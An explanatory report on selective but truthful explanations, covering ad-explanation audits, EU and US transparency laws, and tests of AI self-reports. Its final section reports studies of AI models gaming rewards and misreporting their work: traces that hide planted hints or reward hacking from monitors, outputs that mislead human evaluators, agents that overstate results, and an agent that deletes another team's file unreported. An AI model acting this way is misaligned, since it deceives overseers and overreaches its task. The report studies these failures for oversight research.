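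Companies have also given reasons for what they leave out. Facebook's list of what it had inferred about each user contained nothing from data brokers. Andreou and colleagues cite a Facebook representative who said this was deliberate, because Facebook had not collected the data itself. Quartz's *Why am I seeing this ad explanations on Facebook are incomplete* reports that the company responded to their audit by pointing to users' dislike of "creepiness". For example, users preferred being told that they were loyal to a brand over seeing their exact purchases. But they also wanted specific explanations. Leaving out unsettling details may respect users' wishes, but it also lets the company avoid their objections.

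Technical limits are another reason. *Algorithmic Transparency in Personalized Advertising* (2023), by Meta employees Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, describes building the updated ad explanations. Meta's models connect activity to ads in ways people don't find intuitive, several models work in sequence, and the explanation has to appear within one or two seconds. These conditions make a simplified explanation almost inevitable. The team used metrics to guide its work, and the choice of metric matters because satisfaction ratings barely distinguished useful explanations from empty ones in the Social Security experiment.

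Meta's announcement of the same update contains the clearest public statement about trust. Pavón wrote that the company aimed "to help people feel more secure" and to increase its accountability. Meta therefore hoped to change how people felt as well as what they knew. This isn't evidence of manipulation, since a good explanation could honestly make people feel more secure.

None of these audits, interviews or company statements documents a complete case of manipulation, in which a provider sought unearned trust, selected a true explanation to win it, and measurably raised trust as a result. The strongest evidence of selection comes from Facebook's 2018 explanations, which gave a true reason but apparently favoured the least revealing one. However, the researchers who found this didn't measure users' trust, and they doubted that Facebook meant to mislead anyone. If a company had tested several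 wordings, the missing evidence would be in its records of which versions it tried, how users responded and why it chose the one it kept.

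## Transparency laws: what they require and what a misleading explanation can satisfy

Researchers outside a company can rarely find out how it chose an explanation, but a regulator or court can order the company to hand over its records. Several laws in the European Union and the United States now require organizations to explain automated decisions. Most of these laws require true statements in clear language. They vary more on whether the explanation must be complete, and none of the laws discussed below requires anyone to test what people believe after reading it.

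| Duty | Who receives the explanation | What it must contain | Who enforces it | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU privacy law (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | The affected person, on request | The logic of the decision | Data protection authorities and courts | True and clear; completeness unsettled |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The organization using the system | Instructions, including accuracy and limits | Market surveillance authorities | True, complete and clear |
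| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Staff who oversee the system | What they need to interpret outputs and resist automation bias | Market surveillance authorities | Staff must be able to understand |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Market surveillance authorities | Clear; only "main" elements |
| US Regulation B | A rejected credit applicant | The specific principal reasons | Federal regulators, and applicants through lawsuits | True; every principal reason |
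| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | The affected person | The decision and the system's role | The state attorney general | Plain language; no reasons required |

### European privacy law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Article 15(1)(h) gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A company doesn't necessarily avoid these duties by having an employee sign off on a score. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

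The leading case on what counts as meaningful is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain facts about her equal weight. It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which contradicted the decision.

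The court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, which rules out false explanations. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The ruling therefore also gives people some protection against padding.

The ruling is less clear about how to select what goes into an explanation. CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the system used, and the court read the article as covering "all relevant information" about the procedure. But it also suggested that the Austrian court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The ruling gives no rule for choosing among several such explanations.

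The ruling doesn't guarantee that people can check an explanation themselves either. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended giving CK the formula, her value on each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated the same way, so she could test whether the formula was real. The Austrian court worried that companies could otherwise give incorrect information. The Court of Justice did not make the expert's list a minimum requirement. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

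A newer EU directive on consumer credit adds a right to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment and to human review. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026.

### The AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has extra rules for "high-risk" systems, which include most tools that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the developer to provide instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". This is the strictest wording in the table, but the instructions go to the organization using the system, such as an employer or bank, and not to the applicant.

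Article 14 requires developers to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, and Skitka's lessons on automation bias reduced only some of the students' errors. A developer could plausibly claim to comply by providing a warning and some training, even if overseers still accepted most wrong outputs.

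Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it covers decisions in which a person has the final say. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the courts haven't yet decided which elements count as the main ones.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems in hiring, credit and similar fields to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Articles 13 and 14 and the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but people probably can't use it until the classification rules apply.

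The act's ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), has applied since February 2025. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Few explanations would meet all these conditions.

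### American lenders

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating by sex, race and several other traits. Regulation B, which implements it, entitles rejected applicants to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the regulation's official commentary, a lender with a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

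As written, this is the strongest protection in the table against selective explanations to applicants. But the commentary also lets the lender name a factor without describing how or why it counted against the applicant, and says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender must therefore choose the principal reasons, and the commentary describes two acceptable methods. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants.

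The two methods can give different answers. Suppose a lender's scoring system has a pass mark of 50 and illegally gives men 10 points and women none. A woman who scores 41 fails, but she would have scored 51 and passed if she were a man.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants | Shortfall by first method | Shortfall by second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
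| Employment contract | 8 | 16 | 17 | 8 | 9 |
| Income | 33 | 29 | 45 | None | 12 |
| Sex | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the lender reports the two largest shortfalls, the first method gives her contract and her sex, and the second gives her income and her contract. The second letter follows an approved method but omits her sex, which was enough to decide the result. A court could still find that sex was a principal reason, and a lender with only three factors would struggle to justify reporting only two. The omission would be easier to excuse if the model had dozens of inputs.

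The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, issued guidance on AI in 2022 and 2023. Under this guidance, a lender can't excuse a vague or inaccurate reason by pointing to the complexity of its model, or tick the nearest item on a sample form if that item isn't the real reason. In May 2025 the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a broad retreat from regulating this way. But its guidance on AI only interpreted existing law, so lenders must still comply with the act and Regulation B.

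### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026), the new law drops impact assessments, mandatory risk management and the duty of reasonable care. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to tools that materially influence decisions in fields such as employment, lending, housing and education. It excludes advertising and product recommendations, so it would not cover the ad explanations that researchers audited. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

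Within 30 days of a refusal, the organization must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and explain how to correct wrong data or ask for a human review. If the person asks, it must also list the categories and sources of the personal data used. The act doesn't require the organization to give reasons for the refusal. The employer in the hiring example could therefore write that an automated tool had scored the application and a recruiter had reviewed the score, without mentioning the gap in employment.

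The attorney general's office has tried to close this gap with detailed rules. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) requires organizations to give accurate and specific principal reasons. If a score or an inference about the person was among those reasons, the organization must disclose it and the data behind it. The draft also bans disclosures "written or presented in a way that is unfair, deceptive, false, or misleading". This ban would cover a letter that is accurate but gives a false impression, which the other duties address less directly.

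The draft has weaknesses too. It accepts "credit score and length of employment" as a specific enough reason, even if the company doesn't indicate which mattered more. A company may also withhold trade secrets, but it must tell the applicant that it has withheld something, which at least gives the applicant a reason to be sceptical. The applicant gets no such notice when a company gives one true reason in place of another.

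The final rules may differ from this draft. The Colorado Attorney General's office must adopt rules before 1 January, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It revised the draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the revision still goes beyond the act. One complaint is that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a company's model operates. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups have asked for stronger rules.

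Colorado's act also addresses automation bias more directly than the EU's. People can ask for a human review where this is commercially reasonable, and the reviewer must consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output". This regulates what reviewers do as well as what they are aware of, but the act includes no way to measure whether they comply. The October draft presumes that a tool influenced a decision if the decision-maker looked at its output and reached the same result. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation. The objection is fair for a single decision, since a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool. Over many decisions, a regulator could learn more from the over-reliance rate, which is the share of the tool's wrong outputs that reviewers accept.

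California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day and require more detail about how a tool produced its output. But *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the rules apply only where a tool substantially replaces human decision-making. A company can therefore avoid them by having someone review each output, if the reviewer understands it, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

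### One refusal under each rule

Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that sends a rejected woman a letter truthfully citing her income, job tenure and loan size, but omitting that she would also have got the loan as a man. Treating her worse because of her sex is illegal under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and a 2004 EU directive on goods and services. Whether the letter is also illegal is a separate question. It matters because she may never learn about the discrimination if the bank can lawfully leave it out.

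In the United States, the letter probably breaches Regulation B. Changing her sex alone would have reversed the decision, so it is hard to argue that sex wasn't a principal reason. The bank's best defence would be that it used an accepted method for ranking reasons and that sex came too far down the list. No rule makes a factor a principal reason just because changing it alone would reverse the decision.

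Colorado's act would require little more in the letter. A lender that sends the federal notice doesn't need to send a second one if the first contains what the act requires. But if the woman asked which categories of data the bank had used, an honest answer would have to include her sex. If she had applied for a job, an employer could satisfy the act without giving any reason. Under the August draft rules, the employer would have to name her sex if that was a principal reason, and a letter that hid this would also risk being misleading.

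In the EU, the letter alone probably doesn't satisfy Article 15(1)(h), because it doesn't tell her that the bank used her sex. A more careful bank could list sex among twenty kinds of data it used and give the same counterfactual about income, tenure and loan size. She would then know that the bank used her sex, but not that this changed the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires the bank to explain the principles it actually applied, which suggests that even this disclosure is inadequate. But the court has also approved of counterfactuals, so the bank could argue that its explanation is enough, and no ruling has settled the question.

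The answer under the GDPR also depends on the trait. Article 22(4) generally forbids basing automated decisions on sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or health, unless the person explicitly consents or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. The GDPR does not class sex as sensitive data, so the woman would have to rely on discrimination law and the GDPR's general rules.

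Once Article 86 of the AI Act applies, she could argue that a fact that reversed the decision by itself must be one of its main elements. This seems right, but the bank could reply that income and job tenure were the main elements for most applicants. The ban on manipulation would probably not help her. She would have to show that an AI system had used a manipulative technique to change a decision of hers, perhaps whether to appeal, but it was the bank that chose what to put in the letter. Her case would be stronger if the bank had used a program like Li and Yin's to choose the explanation most likely to make her give up.

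### Do duties to explain invite persuasion?

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that the usual explanation methods are unsuitable for meeting legal duties. An engineer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation, but a bank that has rejected someone may prefer one that ends the dispute. The paper calls the bank's situation adversarial because the giver and the recipient of the explanation have opposing interests. Post-hoc methods often give different explanations of the same decision, so the bank can choose the one that suits it. The paper concludes that other mechanisms can often achieve the law's aims better.

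If they are right, a duty to explain could make matters worse. A bank that must write to every rejected applicant has a reason to learn which letters bring the fewest complaints, and it can cite those letters as evidence of compliance.

Their argument concerns methods such as LIME and SHAP, and a lender could avoid much of the ambiguity by using a model simple enough to read directly. Such a model makes clear how the score arose, but the lender must still decide which parts of it to mention. In the Regulation B example, the scoring system only adds up points, and the lender could still choose between two sets of reasons.

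Even imperfect explanations arguably help people contest decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union regards enabling people to contest decisions as the main purpose of the right to information about automated decisions. Someone who learns that a bank refused a loan because of a missed payment can show that the payment was made. An explanation can also be evidence against its provider. In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet's description of her good credit was evidence that something was wrong.

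But a contradiction helped CK's case, and a well-chosen true explanation wouldn't contain one. She was also still in court more than five years after an Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, trying to have that ruling enforced over a contract worth €10 a month. Few people would pursue a case for that long because a letter seemed incomplete.

Another reply is that discrimination law applies whatever the explanation says. Colorado's act states outright that neither complying with it nor using an automated tool is a defence against a discrimination claim. But a person needs a reason to suspect discrimination before making a claim, and the selective letter removes the most obvious one.

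European law gives some help to people who get no information. In *Meister*, a 2012 case about a rejected job applicant, the Court of Justice held that an employer's refusal to provide any information can help to establish a presumption of discrimination. An employer that sends a partial explanation has not refused, so it may be in a stronger legal position than one that sends nothing.

US discrimination law may also become less useful against models that disadvantage a group without using the protected trait directly. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing from Regulation B the rule that lending practices with unequal effects can be illegal even if nobody meant to discriminate. The change could protect a lender whose model scores women lower because it relies on facts correlated with sex, though not a lender that scores women lower for being women.

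The replies are convincing about mistakes in a person's data, which the person can recognize and correct. Bordt and colleagues have the better argument about discrimination, because detecting it usually requires comparing many applicants or testing the model. Explanations are still worth requiring so that people can correct their data, but a regulator that relied on them to find discrimination would miss most of it.

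### Fixing the procedure by law

Hinns and colleagues proposed that providers commit to a procedure for choosing explanations, preferably one shared across their industry. Regulation B already comes close to this for lenders, but accepting more than one method weakens it. Regulators could prescribe a single method and require lenders to report every factor whose effect on the decision exceeds a set size.

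A shared method would stop lenders from choosing the one that suits them, but the regulator might still choose badly. If it had prescribed the second method in the example and required two reasons, every lender would have omitted sex in similar cases. A rule could instead require lenders to answer a specific question, such as whether changing only the applicant's sex would have changed the decision. This is easy to compute for a scoring model but harder to apply to a language model that reads a whole CV, where a name or a women's sports team might reveal the applicant's sex. It also would not catch a model that ignores sex but uses facts closely correlated with it.

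### Giving auditors access

An auditor who can run the model doesn't need to trust the company's explanation. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can already demand all the information they need for their work. The AI Act will give market surveillance authorities access to a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and to its source code in limited circumstances.

Access to the model lets an auditor detect discrimination, but the auditor also needs records of the alternatives to see how the company chose its explanations. The Colorado General Assembly requires companies to keep records for three years and gives version numbers and lists of software changes as examples, but it doesn't mention drafts of explanations or tests of how people responded to them. Adding these would be a small change and would supply the evidence that outside researchers have lacked. Companies might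 respond by keeping fewer drafts or running fewer tests, so the rule would also need to require a record of how they chose their explanations.

Enforcement also depends on staffing. For the first budget year, Colorado's act gives the attorney general's office $46,190, based on the assumption that the office will need the equivalent of 0.4 extra full-time employees. Only that office can enforce the act's disclosure rules, because individuals have no right to sue over them. Until 2030, if the office thinks a violation can be corrected, it must give the company 60 days to do so, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. A company caught sending misleading letters for the first time might therefore only have to correct them.

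According to Crenshaw, the office has indicated that it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". That is a reasonable way to introduce a new law, but it could miss an employer that kept its vaguer letter because that letter led to fewer appeals, without intending to deceive anyone.

### Testing explanations on readers

A law could also require companies to test what people believe after reading an explanation. A company would show a letter explaining a decision to people like its applicants, then ask which facts had counted against the applicant and what would have changed the decision. It would compare their answers with the model's behaviour. With a hundred readers, it could estimate the share who held a particular false belief to within about 10 percentage points.

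Consumer law offers a precedent for judging true statements by their effect. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, correct information can be misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive an average consumer and affect a decision about a purchase or contract. A refusal letter may not meet that test, because its recipient may have no such decision left to make. The ban on misleading disclosures in Colorado's August draft would avoid that difficulty, and the attorney general could use reader tests to enforce it.

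The test would have to measure beliefs, not satisfaction, as the Social Security experiment showed. It would suit standard letters better than explanations that a language model writes for each person, because a regulator could test only a sample of those. The company also shouldn't write the questions. Readers of the bank's letter would do well on questions about income and job tenure, and the test would expose the omission only if it included a question about sex. Whoever writes the questions therefore needs to know what the model does, which requires the same access as an audit.

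## Tests of self-reports by AI models and their developers

A self-report is an account that an AI model or its developer gives of its own conduct, reasoning or safety. The party being judged chooses the explanation and often holds most of the evidence, so self-reports are harder to check than a bank's letters, which a regulator with access to the bank's model can compare with it.

Suppose the employer in the hiring example replaces its scoring tool with an AI agent that screens 400 applications and recommends whom to interview. The agent writes a reasoning trace for each applicant and a final report on its work, and its developer has published a safety report. Each of these accounts could be true and still mislead by leaving something out. In a trace, the agent could discuss an applicant's experience at length without mentioning the employment gap that decided its recommendation. In its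 final report, it could state that it opened every application without disclosing that it read only the first page of most. The developer could describe nine tests that the agent passed and omit one that it failed.

### Planting a reason in the question

To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what drove its answer, researchers need to know what drove it, so they usually introduce an influence themselves. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models prompts that favoured a particular answer, for instance by attributing it to an authority. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these prompts changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention the influence.

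Chen and colleagues applied the method in 2025 to reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before answering. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint and, when a model switched to the hinted answer, checked whether its trace acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their traces disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

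Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Several were from late 2025 and early 2026. Written hints changed an answer 10,276 times, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size.

These figures don't show that newer models are more forthcoming. DeepSeek-R1 was in both experiments, and its rate was 74.8% in the later one. Young suggests that the later hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the later experiment defined acknowledgement more broadly.

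The definition matters a good deal. Young's main measure used an AI judge to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for keywords, such as "professor", then sent only the unclear cases to a panel of AI judges.

| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged (main judge) | Acknowledged (keywords and panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
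| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A trace in which the model mentions the professor, then claims to have reached the same answer independently, would pass the keyword search but could fail with the main judge. Such a trace resembles a palter because it includes a true mention but gives a false impression of independence. The ranking of models also depends on the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by keywords and panel (98.9%) but seventh by the main judge (68.3%).

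In some of the silent cases, the hint may not have influenced the answer. A model can change its answer because the prompt is slightly different, and if it happens to choose the hinted answer, it has nothing to acknowledge. Each hint appeared in about 6,000 runs. If 2% of those runs changed to the hinted answer by coincidence, they would make up 18% of the cases for the first hint in the table and 4% for the last. Removing them would raise the first hint's acknowledgment rate from 35.5% to about 44%, still far below the rate for the stolen answer key.

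So the pattern across hints is probably real. The models disclosed rule-breaking more often than deference to a professor or to their own supposed earlier answer. Young cites a similar result by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The hiring agent might therefore mention in its trace that it had found confidential interview notes, but not that it had favoured applicants the recruiter had praised.

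Users often see only the final answer, which may reveal much less than the trace. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt asked the models to select one option, which left little room in the answer for anything else. Asking each model afterwards whether anything in the prompt influenced it would be a fairer test of whether it conceals hints from users.

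### Traces without planted hints

Traces might be more or less complete about ordinary influences than about planted hints, which are unusual. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations of everyday behaviour by changing the input and checking whether the model acts differently. Some traces were unfaithful in the usual sense of giving a reason that the experiments didn't support. Others contained nothing false but omitted important parts of the decision, so a reader could not have predicted from them what the model did.

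A trace can also misrepresent when the model reached its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the internal states of nine open-weight models to estimate when each had settled on an answer, and compared this with when the answer appeared in the text. The two times often differed, most commonly because the model kept writing reasoning after it had settled. The estimates are indirect, and the models were fairly small.

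Reasoning that a model writes after settling on an answer can still be correct, just as a proof can be correct when the mathematician guessed the result first. But a reader may take a long discussion of alternatives as evidence that the model was still considering them. If the hiring agent decided to reject an applicant after reading the first line of a CV, three more paragraphs weighing the applicant's strengths would make the decision look more careful than it was.

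Even an open statement of the real reason can mislead a reader who lacks context. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), some models departed from a source they were supposed to follow. Claude Sonnet mostly argued in its traces that the source was misinformation before producing an unfaithful output. GPT-4o more often discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the departure. The paper considers the first pattern dangerous for oversight because someone who reads only the trace sees responsible-looking reasoning and can't tell that the model has replaced its assigned task. Someone who also has the instructions could spot the problem from Claude's trace, but not from GPT-4o's.

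Young recounts an argument by Baker and colleagues that an incomplete reasoning trace can still help a monitor, as long as it tends to contain warning signs when the model misbehaves. An overseer who wants to catch cheating needs only one incriminating sentence. This is more realistic than requiring the trace to mirror the model's computation, but it depends on training leaving such sentences in place.

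### When training penalizes the trace

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened when training did not leave them in place. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. If a penalty for hacking also applies to the written reasoning, a model can avoid the penalty by hacking less or by mentioning its hacking less.

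*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a passage on Google's analysis of a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, the frequency of hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty in the first run caused the decline.

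If those solution features are a fair count of hacks, about 11 of every 100 hacks at the start were silent. By the end, those 100 hacks would have become 126, about 46 of them silent. Someone who monitored only the words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by a quarter.

Almost two-thirds of hacks still came with some mention in the traces, so the traces still had some use. The evidence comes from only two runs, and the increase in hacking might have happened without the penalty. But the result shows how a developer could unintentionally weaken a source of evidence by using a training process that penalizes what the model discloses.

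### Training for approval

A similar problem affects what models write about their finished work. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the main model learns to produce outputs that score well. If the raters miss certain errors, this training also rewards wrong answers that look right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The question-answering experiment used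 two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers.

| | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
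| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss between the two answers. The last column is the over-reliance rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. The evaluators did not become lazier either, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs.

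Some of the trained model's arguments selectively quoted the passage to support a wrong answer, and others invented evidence, including statistics. The arguments also became more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed. Kim and colleagues found that such contradictions made people rely less on wrong answers, so the training removed a cue that readers use.

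Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward imitated how their evaluators checked programs, but it was not human approval, so the programming result has a different cause from the one the paper's title suggests. One program from the trained model passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

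The models were small and are now old, and only 10 people evaluated programs. Models trained on correctness itself misled people far less often, so the problem was what the training rewarded. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model built to write flawed code. It did little better than chance on their own models, perhaps because nobody had designed them to mislead.

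### Agents' reports on their own work

Newer agents carry out whole projects, and a busy employer may read only their reports. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, two leading models from mid-2026, 3,000 hours of computing each to invent a training method. Owen and Bye compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

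Sol's method achieved at most 35% of the human method's improvement, or 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training, and Fable's produced no improvement. But both agents' write-ups implied success. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation gave a better score. Fable's write-up mentioned this only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention it. Both write-ups also described the agents' mechanisms in detail, although these mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they were based on.

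Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". An omission of this kind can still make a useless method look effective. If the method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, so an agent that reports only its best score can show an improvement without giving a false number.

The researchers found what the reports had left out because they had the transcripts. In its transcript, Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). A later model, GPT-6 Astra, didn't say that it had based its method partly on the human one, but its transcript showed it searching the starting code for the human method's abbreviation. Owen and Bye say it's unclear how far the agents' behaviour reflected intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence.

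This was one research task, so it can't establish how often agents overstate their results. Agents also leave out failures in more ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the safety company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

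Reading an AI's report more carefully helps little if the facts aren't in it. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that an automated reviewer of AI-written papers can't be trusted in isolation. It also found that reviews revealed three kinds of failure when they took account of the files behind a paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents had six days to work on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering but made no substantial progress on either of the two questions tested. Graders like these are hard to mislead because they have worked on the same question themselves, but few people have done so.

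### Teaching models to confess

The main reply to these findings is that developers can train models to report their own faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that could write a separate "confession" after its answer. According to Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the training scored the model in a quarter of cases on its account of whether it had followed OpenAI's policy, not on how well it had done the task. A separate language model judged the confession's accuracy, and an accurate confession earned the reward even if the model had broken the policy.

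The researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), compare confession training to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained by cheating. They hypothesize that the model has no reason to lie in its confession because it loses nothing by being honest there. In OpenAI's stress tests, the trained model was very likely to confess when it misbehaved.

The weak point of confession training is the judge, which can reward accuracy only when it can tell what happened. If the judge misses a shortcut, a model that confidently denies taking it gets the same reward as an honest model that took none. Training could then reward plausible denials, much as approval training rewarded plausible answers. Fluent text can also reassure language models, as the electricity forecasts showed. Confession training should therefore work best on faults that leave clear evidence, such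 as a changed test file, and less well on faults that are a matter of judgement.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) found in *Spilling the Beans* that briefly training a model to be honest about its answers can also make it more honest in quite different situations. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer had been right. They then gave it longer tasks with a secret instruction, such as booking flights only on one airline even though that cost far more. The original model always denied having a hidden goal, while the trained one nearly always admitted it and made false admissions in at most 1% of cases where there was no such goal.

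However, the model admitted only to having been given the instructions, not to having followed them. It completed its hidden goal in 45% to 100% of attempts, depending on the task, and admitted to having the goal whether or not it had succeeded. It could also read the goal in its prompt, whereas a bias picked up in training is not written down anywhere, and a model may be unable to describe it. After the training, the model was as likely as before to carry out the secret instruction.

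Researchers disagree about whether models can observe their own workings at all. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that models have no separate access to how they reached an answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites introspection research that found causal links between models' self-reports and their internal states. Both could be partly right if models can report some of their internal states but not the full causes of an answer.

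*Split Personality Training* also raises a practical objection to the other methods. Confession training changes the parameters that the model uses for its ordinary work, so it could make that work worse. The paper instead trains a small add-on to report honestly and switches it off while the model does its task, so training it can't affect the model's performance on the task.

### Developers' safety reports

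Developers usually publish a system card or safety report with a new model, describing the tests they ran and the risks they found. They benefit from a favourable account, but they also publish unfavourable findings, such as Google's result on silent hacking. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI led its launch of Sol with the record but disclosed in its system card that the model sometimes cheats.

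The same test results can support very different headlines. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, measured Sol's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often tried to cheat, and the result depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
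|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR published all three figures and stressed how uncertain they were. A developer could truthfully publish any one of them alone. It would prefer the longest to impress customers and the shortest to reassure a regulator.

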